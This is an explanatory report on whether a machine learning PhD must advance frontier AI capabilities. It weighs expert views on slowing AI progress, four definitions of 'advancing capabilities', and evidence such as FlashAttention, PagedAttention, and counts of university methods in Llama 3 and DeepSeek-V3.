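# Whether a machine learning PhD must advance AI capabilities, and how to judge a research group's effect

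## What a machine learning PhD involves and why its effect on AI progress is disputed

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from it, and many of its researchers trained by doing a doctorate (PhD). Some people who want to do one believe that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and fear that their research would speed it up further. Judging whether this fear is justified requires knowing something about what doctoral students do and how companies build the strongest models. It also requires deciding whether faster progress is bad, which well-informed people disagree about.

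### What a doctoral student does

American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, and the median graduate finished 5.7 years after starting the doctoral programme, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. In its 2025 survey of university departments, the Computing Research Association found that AI and machine learning account for the largest share of new computing doctorates in the United States and Canada.

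Georgia Tech's *Machine Learning PhD Handbook* (2026) describes one program's timetable. Students take eleven taught courses. In the second year they sit a qualifying exam on four or five influential papers in their field. Within three years they must find an advisor, the professor who will supervise the thesis, and in the fourth year they propose the thesis to a committee. Then they finish the research, write it up and defend it in a public oral exam.

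A student's advisor matters more to the PhD than its timetable does. Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking How We Discuss the Guidance of Student Researchers in Computing*, distinguished six roles that one computing professor can hold towards the same student. As advisor, the professor approves the thesis, and a student who loses that approval may lose a great deal of time. As manager, the professor finds funding, hires the student as a research assistant and assigns tasks the student must do to keep the job. The two usually also write papers together, so the student's work benefits the professor's career. These roles can conflict, because a manager benefits when a productive student stays, while a good advisor would help the same student finish and leave.

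Funding narrows a student's choice of topic before the PhD begins. Research assistantships are the most common main source of support for computing doctoral students in America, and professors usually pay for them from grants. A former doctoral student in Germany warned in *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* that professors sometimes hire students for one project because a grant covers it, and that a supervisor who dislikes an idea can in practice stop it. Grant committees also favour some topics, which draws people into fashionable areas. The same writer still thought that a PhD leaves more freedom than most jobs do. The amount of freedom varies from group to group.

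Students also have to publish, though the requirement varies by university. Washington State University's *Publication Policy* requires two papers accepted at top-tier conferences or journals by the final defence, one of them before the preliminary exam. Florida State University's *Exception to the PhD Student Publication Requirement* ties the requirement to a list of ranked venues. Under the *Graduation Requirements* of Lanzhou University in China, a doctoral student can qualify with one paper at a venue of the highest class or three at the next level down. University of Oregon's *PhD Requirements* are looser. The thesis should be good enough to yield at least one article, and the department expects most students to write several other papers along the way, many with the advisor. Under any of these rules, a machine learning doctorate normally produces results that anyone can read, including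 the companies that build the largest models.

Many students also spend some months at a company. Internships are optional at Georgia Tech. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi requires one of at least three months to graduate, according to its *PhD in Machine Learning*.

### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. These models stand out for their general capabilities, meaning their abilities across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, planning and coding, rather than for one narrow skill.

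Developers build a language model in several stages, which overlap in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first, in which developers collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The next stage is pretraining, when the model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Software shows it a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the actual continuation, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Because the correct answer is already in the text, nobody has to label it, and the process can run over a large part of everything people have put online. The resulting model has broad knowledge of language and the world but is not yet a useful assistant.

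In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, many of which people wrote or rated. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that led to success.

Pretraining in particular uses enormous amounts of computing power, which researchers call compute. Compute is expensive, so efficiency matters a great deal. A method that reaches the same result with half the arithmetic is worth as much to a developer as twice as many chips. In this report, "bottleneck work" means research on whatever limits frontier progress, above all the efficiency of training large models.

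Few organisations can afford to compete. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recorded that in March 2026 the top tier of a public leaderboard, on which people vote between models' answers, consisted of models from Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. By late November, Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter comparison of the leading companies, described only Anthropic and OpenAI as serious contenders, and put Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

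No university works on anything like that scale. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former student describes regularly dropping experiments for lack of compute, and explains that academics can often show an idea working on a small model but then need someone with a larger budget to like it and try it at scale. So a doctoral student does not build a frontier model at the university. The doctorate can speed up frontier AI only if a developer takes up the student's idea or the student goes to work for a developer.

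### Why some people want AI to progress more slowly

The worry is that a system much more capable than people will arrive before researchers know how to make sure it does what its makers intend, a problem they call alignment. The result could be a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. In November 2026, people who held this view no longer saw the prospect as distant. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, described a growing fear that AI companies are close to building AI that can train a more powerful successor by itself, with some people expecting it as early as the summer of 2027. The three journalists argued against giving up on policy, but they took the fear seriously.

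In an older essay, Rob Bensinger sets out the argument of Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that extra time should help alignment research. Some research goes faster when more people join, but hiring does little to speed up serial research, where each step has to wait for the one before. Soares thought that alignment was short of serial progress, and that more capable models mostly help with work that people can divide up. On this view, anyone who declines to advance capabilities gives the world a little more time, even if nobody else follows, and publishing an advance does more harm than keeping it private.

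In 2022, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours collected the widest set of answers for its *Anonymous advice*. It asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job that advances AI capabilities. It considered these people especially well informed and knew that they disagreed. Eleven replied, and they are identified by number instead of name.

Expert 3 illustrated the argument about serial time with hypothetical figures. Suppose humanity has five years between inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people at most intellectual work) and somebody causing a disaster with it, and that some safety problem takes twenty years to solve without an AGI to study but ten years with one. If the work goes at a steady pace, the five years after AGI cover half of the problem. The other half takes ten years at the slower rate, so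 people must start at least ten years before AGI arrives, and each year by which they hasten its arrival leaves one year less for that work. The argument assumes only that some of the work can begin now and that it cannot all be rushed at the end.

Expert 5 and Expert 9 reached much the same conclusion. Expert 9 called it extremely irresponsible to speed up progress on the theory that better models will make alignment easier to study. Expert 5 objected most to publishing advances, releasing models and drawing more people into the field, and recommended jobs at companies whose research stays closed. Expert 3 likewise allowed for some capabilities work if it stays strictly private. A doctoral student can hardly follow that advice, because theses are public and the degree often depends on published papers. Students who accept these arguments therefore have to rely on their choice of topic, rather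 than on secrecy, to avoid speeding up AI progress.

### Why others think speed is harmless, helpful or impossible to judge

Several respondents to 80,000 Hours doubted that anyone can tell whether faster AI progress is harmful on balance. Expert 4 listed considerations of similar weight on both sides. A shorter wait for AGI leaves less time for alignment research, for governments to prepare, and for careful people to rise to positions of influence. But fewer companies will be competing at the decisive moment, which might make it easier for them to reach an agreement.

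Expert 6 also argued that if companies spend little on training early on, they can multiply their spending all at once when AGI comes within reach, making the last stretch very fast. Spending more now uses up that slack, which gives the world longer to live with and study systems that are nearly AGI. This argument was probably stronger in 2022 than it is now, since companies with compute commitments in the high hundreds of billions have much less slack left. Even then, Expert 6 thought published bottleneck work was probably harmful overall, though not obviously so.

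Other respondents did not dispute that faster AI progress is bad, but denied that one person speeds it up enough to matter. Expert 10 thought the effect of a single engineer or researcher is usually small, and that better safety research or a more useful career can easily outweigh it. Expert 1 thought the same of junior staff at AI companies, but wished the companies would slow down a little. Expert 8 reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more adds about a six-thousandth. This calculation treats all authors as equal, whereas Expert 9 held that the best researchers account for a large part of total progress. We cannot tell from the 80,000 Hours survey whether Expert 8 or Expert 9 is right.

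Expert 8 also thought the line between safety and capabilities too blurred to guide most decisions, and Expert 2 defended particular safety methods that unavoidably improve capabilities. Expert 7 would accept some capabilities research if it brought a large enough benefit of another kind, but advised scepticism by default. Expert 11 cared most about whether the first few companies to build transformative AI can deal with one another in good faith. In this expert's view, a person who noticeably improves those relations may do more good than harm in a capabilities job at a large company, unless they happen to find an insight that brings AGI forward by six months and give it to the company.

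None of the eleven said that faster progress is good in itself, which is not surprising because 80,000 Hours chose to ask people who already take the danger seriously. Outside that group, people commonly assume the opposite. A core course for doctoral students at MBZUAI aims to teach them to advance the state of the art, and the department presents the resulting technologies as a benefit to the world. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely has a straightforward case for speed, since useful medicines, tools and scientific results would arrive sooner. Soares also supported building AGI, according to Rob Bensinger. He thought it would be disastrous never to build it, and wanted it soon once people know how to build it safely. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely disaster is and how much a delay would reduce that likelihood, which facts about universities cannot settle.

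### Three questions about a thesis

The survey was about jobs, mostly at AI companies, and only one of the eleven experts gave advice specifically to students. Expert 6 told them not to worry, because most student projects end up mattering very little and most academic machine learning is not bottleneck work, and advised them to choose the project that would teach them the most. Evidence can more easily bear on how much student projects matter than on whether AGI should come sooner or later.

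Readers who think faster AI progress is harmless or good will find no reason here to avoid a doctorate. For readers who think it is harmful, or cannot rule that out, "does a machine learning PhD advance AI?" is too broad a question. Every thesis may contribute something, if only because every graduate is one more trained researcher. But theses might differ in how much they contribute, perhaps so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Even a very large difference is no use to applicants who cannot see it before joining a group, and leaving a group later is risky. At Georgia Tech, either the student or the advisor may end the arrangement at any time, but a student who leaves an advisor usually has one or two semesters to find another before facing dismissal.

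## What counts as advancing AI capabilities

Whether a machine learning PhD must advance AI capabilities depends on what "advancing AI capabilities" means. The phrase has at least four meanings in use, so two people can agree on every fact about a thesis and still disagree about whether it advances capabilities. For example, a student who trains a program to find tumours in hospital scans has advanced AI in the sense of making a computer better at something, but people who fear that AGI will arrive too soon seldom have tumour detection in mind.

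### Four definitions

The task definition is the loosest and counts a better score on any task as an advance. If the best earlier program found 91% of the tumours in a set of scans and the student's program finds 93%, that counts as an advance. So does a small improvement in forecasting rainfall.

The general-capabilities definition leaves out narrow skills like these. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to judging how research bears on catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) count only what a model can do on typical tasks. They do so because of the no free lunch theorem, under which no learning method beats all others on every possible task. To find out whether a method raises general capabilities, they suggest measuring something that tends to rise with them, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) or scores in Atari video games. For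 today's language models, tests of reasoning and coding would be closer equivalents.

A method can pass that test on a small model in a university laboratory without any company noticing it. Under the uptake definition, such a method does not count, because a result advances AI only if frontier developers use it to build or run their models.

The timing definition is the strictest. A result counts only if the best models would have reached the same level of capability later without it, and the length of that delay is the work's capability impact. This definition matters most to people who want more time for alignment research. A developer can use a student's method without gaining any time, for instance if its own staff were about to find something equivalent.

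Work that meets a stricter definition usually meets the looser ones too, but not always. A developer might adopt a student's filter for violent images without any gain in general capabilities. A result that no developer uses might still speed up progress by attracting money. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey counted this as an indirect effect of capabilities research, which can encourage others to invest in similar work or to spend more on training large models.

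### Bottleneck work and work that others would have done

Expert 6 identified research with a direct effect on timing by asking whether it was bottleneck work, meaning work on a plausible obstacle to AGI. Expert 6 was thinking mainly of training large models that have a broad understanding of the world. A researcher might make this training more efficient by improving the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts the network's numbers) or the hardware, or by storing each number with fewer digits. Expert 6 thought that most academic machine learning has other aims, though this is one person's judgement and not a count. A student can apply the criterion to a thesis proposal in a few minutes.

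However, Expert 6's list of bottlenecks needs updating because it leaves out training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of the recent progress in software came from better training data. A student who avoided optimizers and architectures but found a much better way to select training text could be working on a bottleneck without realising it.

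Expert 6 also noted that some bottleneck work changes less than it appears to. It may suit only today's chips, software or models, so nobody can build on it for long, or it may closely resemble what other people are doing anyway. In the second case, the work's counterfactual contribution is smaller than its gross contribution. The gross contribution is everything that followed from the student's result, and the counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a student publishes a method that saves a developer 5% of its compute, and another group would have published the same method six weeks later. The gross contribution is the whole saving for as long as the developer uses the method, but the counterfactual contribution is only six weeks of that saving.

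Both quantities concern only capabilities, but some people care more about the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He recommended differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons.

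Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, took climate policy as their model because governments have reduced climate risk by advancing low-emission substitutes. Their approach requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and change how soon it arrives, and they judged that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

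A thesis can advance capabilities in absolute terms or relative to safety. One that brings the frontier forward by a day and also makes models much easier to control advances capabilities in absolute terms, but it may still leave the world safer. Someone who thinks that every day matters will still regret the lost day. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers judge their work by the balance between safety and capabilities and measure its effect on both, because safety methods can raise general capabilities as a side effect. The principle does not settle which technologies are dangerous on balance. In the same 2002 essay, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early because it would help against other threats.

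### Why a field that prizes performance may not move the frontier

Judging by its best-known papers, machine learning research is mostly about raising scores. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, noting every quality presented as desirable in research. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. But 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need, and 98% mentioned no possible harm.

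These percentages come from highly cited papers, which Birhane and colleagues chose because such papers shape the field. In the later two years, 55% of them had at least one author at a company. The average doctoral student's paper may be different. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately about which values a given paper expressed, although they agreed well about which values were most common overall. More importantly, the study recorded what authors praise rather than what their work achieves.

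According to Birhane and colleagues, authors normally use "performance" to mean a measured improvement over past work, by some metric, on some dataset, which is almost word for word the task definition. For example, they quote a claim to have beaten earlier methods at predicting which molecules bind to part of the immune system. The figure of 96% is therefore good evidence that influential machine learning papers try to raise scores, but very weak evidence that they raise general capabilities. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) also identifies performance, along with novelty and efficiency, as one of ten values popular across computer science.

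Work on efficiency comes closer to addressing bottlenecks. In papers that praised efficiency, the term usually referred to a method's ability to handle larger models or more data. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. But an efficient algorithm for a small statistical problem also counts as efficiency work, and most such algorithms don't affect the cost of training a frontier model.

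Even improvements to language models have mostly been small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured improvements by compute-equivalent gain. A new method has a gain of f if it needs only 1/f as much compute as the old one to reach the same performance. They took a small modern model, swapped out its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes gave a gain of less than 1.5. Together, the changes they tested gave a gain of 7.9, well below the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

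Two changes accounted for most of the progress. One was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time, to the transformer, which processes a whole passage at once. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The gains from both grow with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

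That is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The reconstructed total of 3,360 is also still well short of 22,000, and the experiments did not cover training data or reinforcement learning. Still, the general picture is believable, and it explains how a great many papers can report better performance while a handful of ideas produce most of the improvement. It is not wholly reassuring to a cautious student, though, because an idea whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive on the small models that a university can afford, so neither the student nor the advisor may recognise it as important.

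### Five theses

Five imaginary theses show how much the choice of definition matters. The table gives the most likely answer for an ordinary thesis of each kind.

| Thesis | Better score on some task? | Better general capabilities? | Do frontier developers use it? | Does the frontier move sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour classifier | Yes | No | Very unlikely | No |
| Generalization bound | No | No | Very unlikely | No |
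| New optimizer | Yes | Yes, on small models | Seldom | Usually no |
| Audit of a dataset | Not by itself | Only after retraining | Possible | Possible |
| Application of an existing model | Yes | No | Very unlikely | No, except through investment |

A student who builds a more accurate tumour classifier clearly improves performance on a narrow task. The work would advance general capabilities only if the student invented a training method that also worked on ordinary images or text. An applicant can therefore learn more by asking what is new in the method than by looking at the medical subject.

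A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on those it learned from. The student may prove it without training any model, so it doesn't count as advancing capabilities even under the task definition. Somebody might later use the theorem to design a better training method, but that would be separate research that might not succeed. Expert 6 thought that theory projects and applications to real-world problems both deserve less scrutiny than work on AGI, even if somebody could call them "capabilities".

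The new optimizer is bottleneck work by Expert 6's definition, and its author will probably announce a large speed-up. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested inventors' claims that their optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. They tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care, on models of four sizes, and found that many earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing one setting in a popular recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best rivals were up to 1.4 times as fast on models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, still far below frontier size.

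Developers had mostly ignored the new optimizers. Wen and colleagues name one notable exception, Kimi K2, a large language model from China whose developers used a variant of an optimizer called Muon. A student who works on optimizers therefore cannot dismiss the possibility that developers will use the results.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. At that pace, a 1.1-fold speed-up would give a developer that adopts the optimizer the equivalent of about three and a half weeks of growth in compute (log 1.1 ÷ log 4.1 of a year). This rough figure assumes that the speed-up does not shrink any further at frontier scale. The capability impact is smaller if other people would soon have found the same optimizer.

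A student might audit a dataset by searching a large collection of web text for duplicates, private information and leaked exam questions. Publishing the findings raises no score, and removing the leaked questions may well lower some, but the audit may do more for general capabilities than the optimizer if it shows developers how to pick better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the improvements in models from 2019 onwards with the improvements in data. Taken at face value, their result implies that data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, but they caution against reading it that simply. Gundlach and colleagues, who are more reserved, mention a claim that one carefully filtered dataset made pretraining ten times as efficient, but add that most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one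 another. An audit that releases a better filter might have a large effect on capabilities, but one that only documents private information is unlikely to.

Finally, a student might apply an existing model, for instance by using a commercial language model to sort court records. This can greatly improve results on that task without changing the model. Such work is most likely to affect frontier capabilities through funding, since useful applications bring developers revenue and encourage investment, but a single thesis adds very little to either. If the student also invents a general technique for making models plan or use tools, that technique needs a separate judgement.

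So the claim that a machine learning PhD must advance AI capabilities is nearly true only under the task definition. Nearly every student who builds or applies models and has to publish will improve some score, though there are exceptions, such as the generalization bound. The claim is false under the general-capabilities definition, because the tumour classifier and the court records are ordinary machine learning theses and neither makes models more capable in general. It is also false under the uptake and timing definitions, at least for a thesis's results. Developers ignore even most new optimizers, and a result they do use may only replace one that somebody else was about to publish.

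## How often university research ends up in frontier models

Some university research ends up in frontier models, including some that began as doctoral work. In the best available count, about a fifth of the methods behind two leading open models (models that anyone can download) came from universities. But very few university papers contribute to frontier models. People who argue about whether a PhD advances AI often consider only one of these facts.

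### FlashAttention

The clearest case is FlashAttention, a faster way to do a transformer's central calculation. Tri Dao and Daniel Fu were doctoral students at Stanford when they and their colleagues described it in *FlashAttention* (2022).

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token (a word or piece of a word) use information from the others. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how much the other token matters to the first. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values. A text of N tokens has N² scores, so GPT-2, a 2019 language model that handled up to 1,024 tokens at once, computed up to about a million scores each time it did this calculation.

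A million scores take up about two megabytes, and that is awkward for the chip. An A100, the NVIDIA chip that Dao and colleagues used, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. It also has memory roughly ten times as fast, but only 192 kilobytes of it beside each of its 108 processors. The standard method therefore keeps the scores in main memory:

1. The chip reads the queries and keys, computes the scores and writes the whole table of scores to main memory.
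2. It reads the table back, applies softmax and writes a second table of the same size, containing the weights.
3. It reads the weights and the values and writes the output.

FlashAttention never writes either table to main memory. It loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, goes through the queries block by block, computes the scores for each pair of blocks, updates the output and throws the scores away. Softmax makes this difficult, because it divides each weight by a total over all of a token's scores, including those in blocks that the chip has not reached. The program therefore stores two numbers for each token: the highest score so far, m, and the total so far, ℓ. When a new block changes the highest score from m to m′, the new total is

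ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + the sum of e^(s − m′) over the new scores s

and the program rescales the partial output to match. Suppose a token's scores are 1 and 3 in one block and 5 in the next. After the first block, m is 3 and ℓ is e^(−2) + 1 = 1.135. After the second, m′ is 5 and ℓ′ is 1.135 × e^(−2) + 1 = 1.154. Adding e^(−4) + e^(−2) + 1 in one go gives the same number, so the method is exact.

During training, the chip needs the weights again to work out how to adjust the network. FlashAttention recomputes them from the two stored numbers, which takes extra arithmetic but avoids further memory traffic. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, while traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. Running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. At the A100's memory speed, moving 40.3 gigabytes takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, so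 traffic took up about half to two thirds of the standard method's running time.

Attention is only one part of training, so whole training runs sped up less. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 about three times as fast as widely used software did, but they beat the record for training BERT-large, an older Google model, by only 15%. The record holders had presumably already optimized their software, and the training texts were only 512 tokens long. At that length, a frontier developer with good engineers would probably see a speedup closer to 15% than to threefold, though the gain is larger on longer texts.

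Developers adopted FlashAttention quickly. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists it among the methods Meta used for Llama 3, and *FlashAttention-3* (2024) thanks an engineer for building it into PyTorch, the software many researchers use to write their networks. Being exact helped the method spread, because developers can check an exact method in a short test but have to train a large model to find out whether an approximation reduces quality.

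Dao and various co-authors have since revised the method three times. The second version divided the work better among a chip's processors (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, a 2026 survey of attention methods). The third ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the second on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, and the fourth is for their successor, Blackwell. Blackwell chips multiply matrices twice as fast as Hopper chips but improved much less at computing exponentials, which softmax needs, so the fourth version approximates the exponentials with polynomials (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Company engineers are still building on this design. Stashuk, Yu and Shah, two of them at Meta, made the fourth version 7.3% faster on average across 24 of its own test cases (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, 2026).

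Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey gave less weight to work on bottlenecks that suits only today's chips. Each version of FlashAttention is work of that kind, but the underlying idea has lasted through three generations of chips.

### Other university methods that developers use

PagedAttention, a method for running models rather than training them, came from the University of California, Berkeley. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the server stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Because an answer's length isn't known in advance, older systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each answer, and much of it stayed empty. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) applies a technique from operating systems, dividing the stored data into small blocks that can sit anywhere in memory.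 The accompanying program, vLLM, served two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems, with no loss of accuracy.

Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) reported in *vAttention* that other serving software, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, soon supported PagedAttention. They also found that in one widely used program, the paged version took up to 37% longer to process a prompt, and they proposed a way to avoid paging in the attention code. PagedAttention makes models cheaper to run without making them more capable. But during reinforcement learning, a model attempts a great many tasks, so faster serving also makes that part of training cheaper.

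Much smaller projects have stayed in use longer. Byte-pair encoding, which three researchers at the University of Edinburgh published in 2015 for machine translation, splits rare words into common fragments so that a model can handle words that weren't in its training data. AdamW, the standard optimizer that Wen and colleagues compared with its rivals, came from a German university in 2017. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model from China, use both methods. Going by Barnett's estimates, a single H100, a more recent NVIDIA chip, running at full speed could repeat all the published byte-pair experiments in two and a half hours and the AdamW experiments in five. A student therefore cannot assume that a project that needs little compute will have no effect on frontier models.

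### Counting the methods in two open models

Individual success stories don't show how often university research ends up in frontier models. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the published descriptions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors and listed every pretraining method that the developers reported using or named as an inspiration. Barnett labels seven of the 36 entries (19%) as academic and the rest as industrial. The academic ones are byte-pair encoding, AdamW, FlashAttention, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network in range, a way to split long texts across chips, a way to divide tasks within a chip, and the practice of finishing training on especially good data.

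This figure is probably somewhat too low, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. Nine of the 36 methods were developed at Meta or DeepSeek and used in that same company's model. Leaving them out raises the academic share to seven of 27, or about a quarter. Some methods labeled industrial also involved students. Barnett counts LLM.int8(), a method for storing a model's numbers in fewer digits, as industrial, but its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington who worked with Meta. The list also leaves out post-training, for which Llama 3's developers used direct preference optimization, another Stanford method.

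Universities seem to contribute less now than they did. Three of the four methods from before 2018 are academic, but only four of the 32 later ones are. These are small numbers, and both models date from 2024, so neither would count as a frontier model today.

An individual paper's chance of reaching a frontier model is far lower than 19%. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of how researchers in human-computer interaction use language models, cites a count of 16,979 papers about language models that appeared online between 2018 and 2023. Only three of Barnett's seven academic methods date from those years. Frontier developers surely used more than three, since Barnett covered one stage of training in two families of models and developers don't cite everything. But even if they used 300, that would be less than 2% of the papers counted.

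*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that companies published the most papers about language models in the early years, but that several universities, including Tsinghua and Zhejiang in China, had overtaken them by 2024. Companies still publish more of the influential work. A study of 173 notable models and several hundred thousand papers, summarised in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), found that industry teams' papers were more often highly cited and introduced more record-setting models.

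### Research that developers left behind

Some university research had no effect on frontier models because the field changed direction. Before 2018, a language researcher typically chose one task, such as judging whether a film review was favourable, and designed and trained a small network for it. Then OpenAI and Google showed that a single network pretrained on general text could do many such tasks with little further training. Most of the tricks researchers had found for their own tasks no longer mattered.

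Work on LSTMs lost its relevance in much the same way when the transformer replaced them. Researchers had proposed many variations on the original design, but Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that most of these helped little even before the transformer.

Other work targeted a bottleneck but did little to relieve it. For years, researchers tried to speed up attention by approximating it. Many of their methods needed far less arithmetic, but Dao and colleagues noted that they often ran no faster in practice and had not been widely adopted, because their designers had ignored the time spent moving data. These researchers were working on the same problem as FlashAttention and could have described their aims in almost the same words. An applicant who sees "efficient attention" on a group's website therefore can't tell whether the group's work will have a large effect or none.

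A more recent kind of academic paper tests existing models, and many of these papers are out of date when they appear. *Frontier Lag* (2026) identified the strongest model tested in each of several thousand papers. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, that model was GPT-3.5, from 2022, or an older model. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common was still GPT-4o, from 2024. Developers can seldom learn how to improve a current model from tests of one they have already replaced.

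Most machine learning PhDs very likely add little to frontier capabilities, but the usual argument for this is a weaker guide to any particular thesis. People who make it often cite examples like the single-task networks, and they expect much recent work, for instance on understanding video, to become obsolete too once general models do the same job better. Byte-pair encoding also came from research on a single task, translation, before GPT existed. It survived because it is applied to the text before any network processes it, so it worked just as well when the networks changed. A student guessing whether a method will last can therefore look at what it depends on, such as a particular network design.

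### The gap in computing power

The usual explanation for universities' declining role is that they can't afford the computers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models, meaning those that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at something. It classed a model as large if it used more compute than three quarters of its contemporaries. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies working alone built 16 and universities working alone built one.

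Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware that researchers reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021. Teams with at least one industry author had hardware five times as powerful as other teams', and about 30% of them had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. University researchers have adapted by choosing topics that need less compute or studying models that companies have released.

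Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reached similar conclusions in *Science* in 2023. According to Eastwood's summary in *Study*, an article from MIT's business school, companies built the largest model of the year 96% of the time, and their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Stanford HAI reports that industry's share of all notable models had passed 90% by 2025.

The labels in such data are rough. The AI Index and Besiroglu and colleagues both draw on data from Epoch AI. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), Epoch AI counts a model as a collaboration only if universities and companies each supplied at least 30% of the authors. If two of a model's ten authors are doctoral students and the rest work for a company, the model counts as industrial.

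More importantly, these figures show who trains models, while a thesis is more likely to contribute a method, which can be much cheaper to develop. The Google researchers who invented the transformer trained all of its first versions on one machine with eight chips, and Barnett estimates that a laboratory with eight H100s could have developed about half of the 36 methods on the list. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the news site Transformer, argues that a university could have afforded the work behind the first GPT, which OpenAI published in 2018.

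So lack of compute can't fully explain why universities produced only seven of the 36 methods. Companies also run into some problems first. Eight of the nine methods on Barnett's list for spreading training across many chips came from industry, and hardly anyone else trains on thousands of chips. Companies also concentrate on whatever improves their products, whereas academic interests are more diverse, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out.

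Access to compute may matter more in future. In Barnett's data, the compute used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold per year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If that continues, developing a typical new method in 2028 will take around a thousand H100s, which few doctoral students will have.

### Where the largest gains came from

Counting methods treats all of them as equally important, which they clearly are not. Studies of algorithmic progress try to measure how much better methods have improved AI. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate of a 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain. They started from a known formula for a language model's prediction error, L:

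L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and text. They fitted versions of this formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023.

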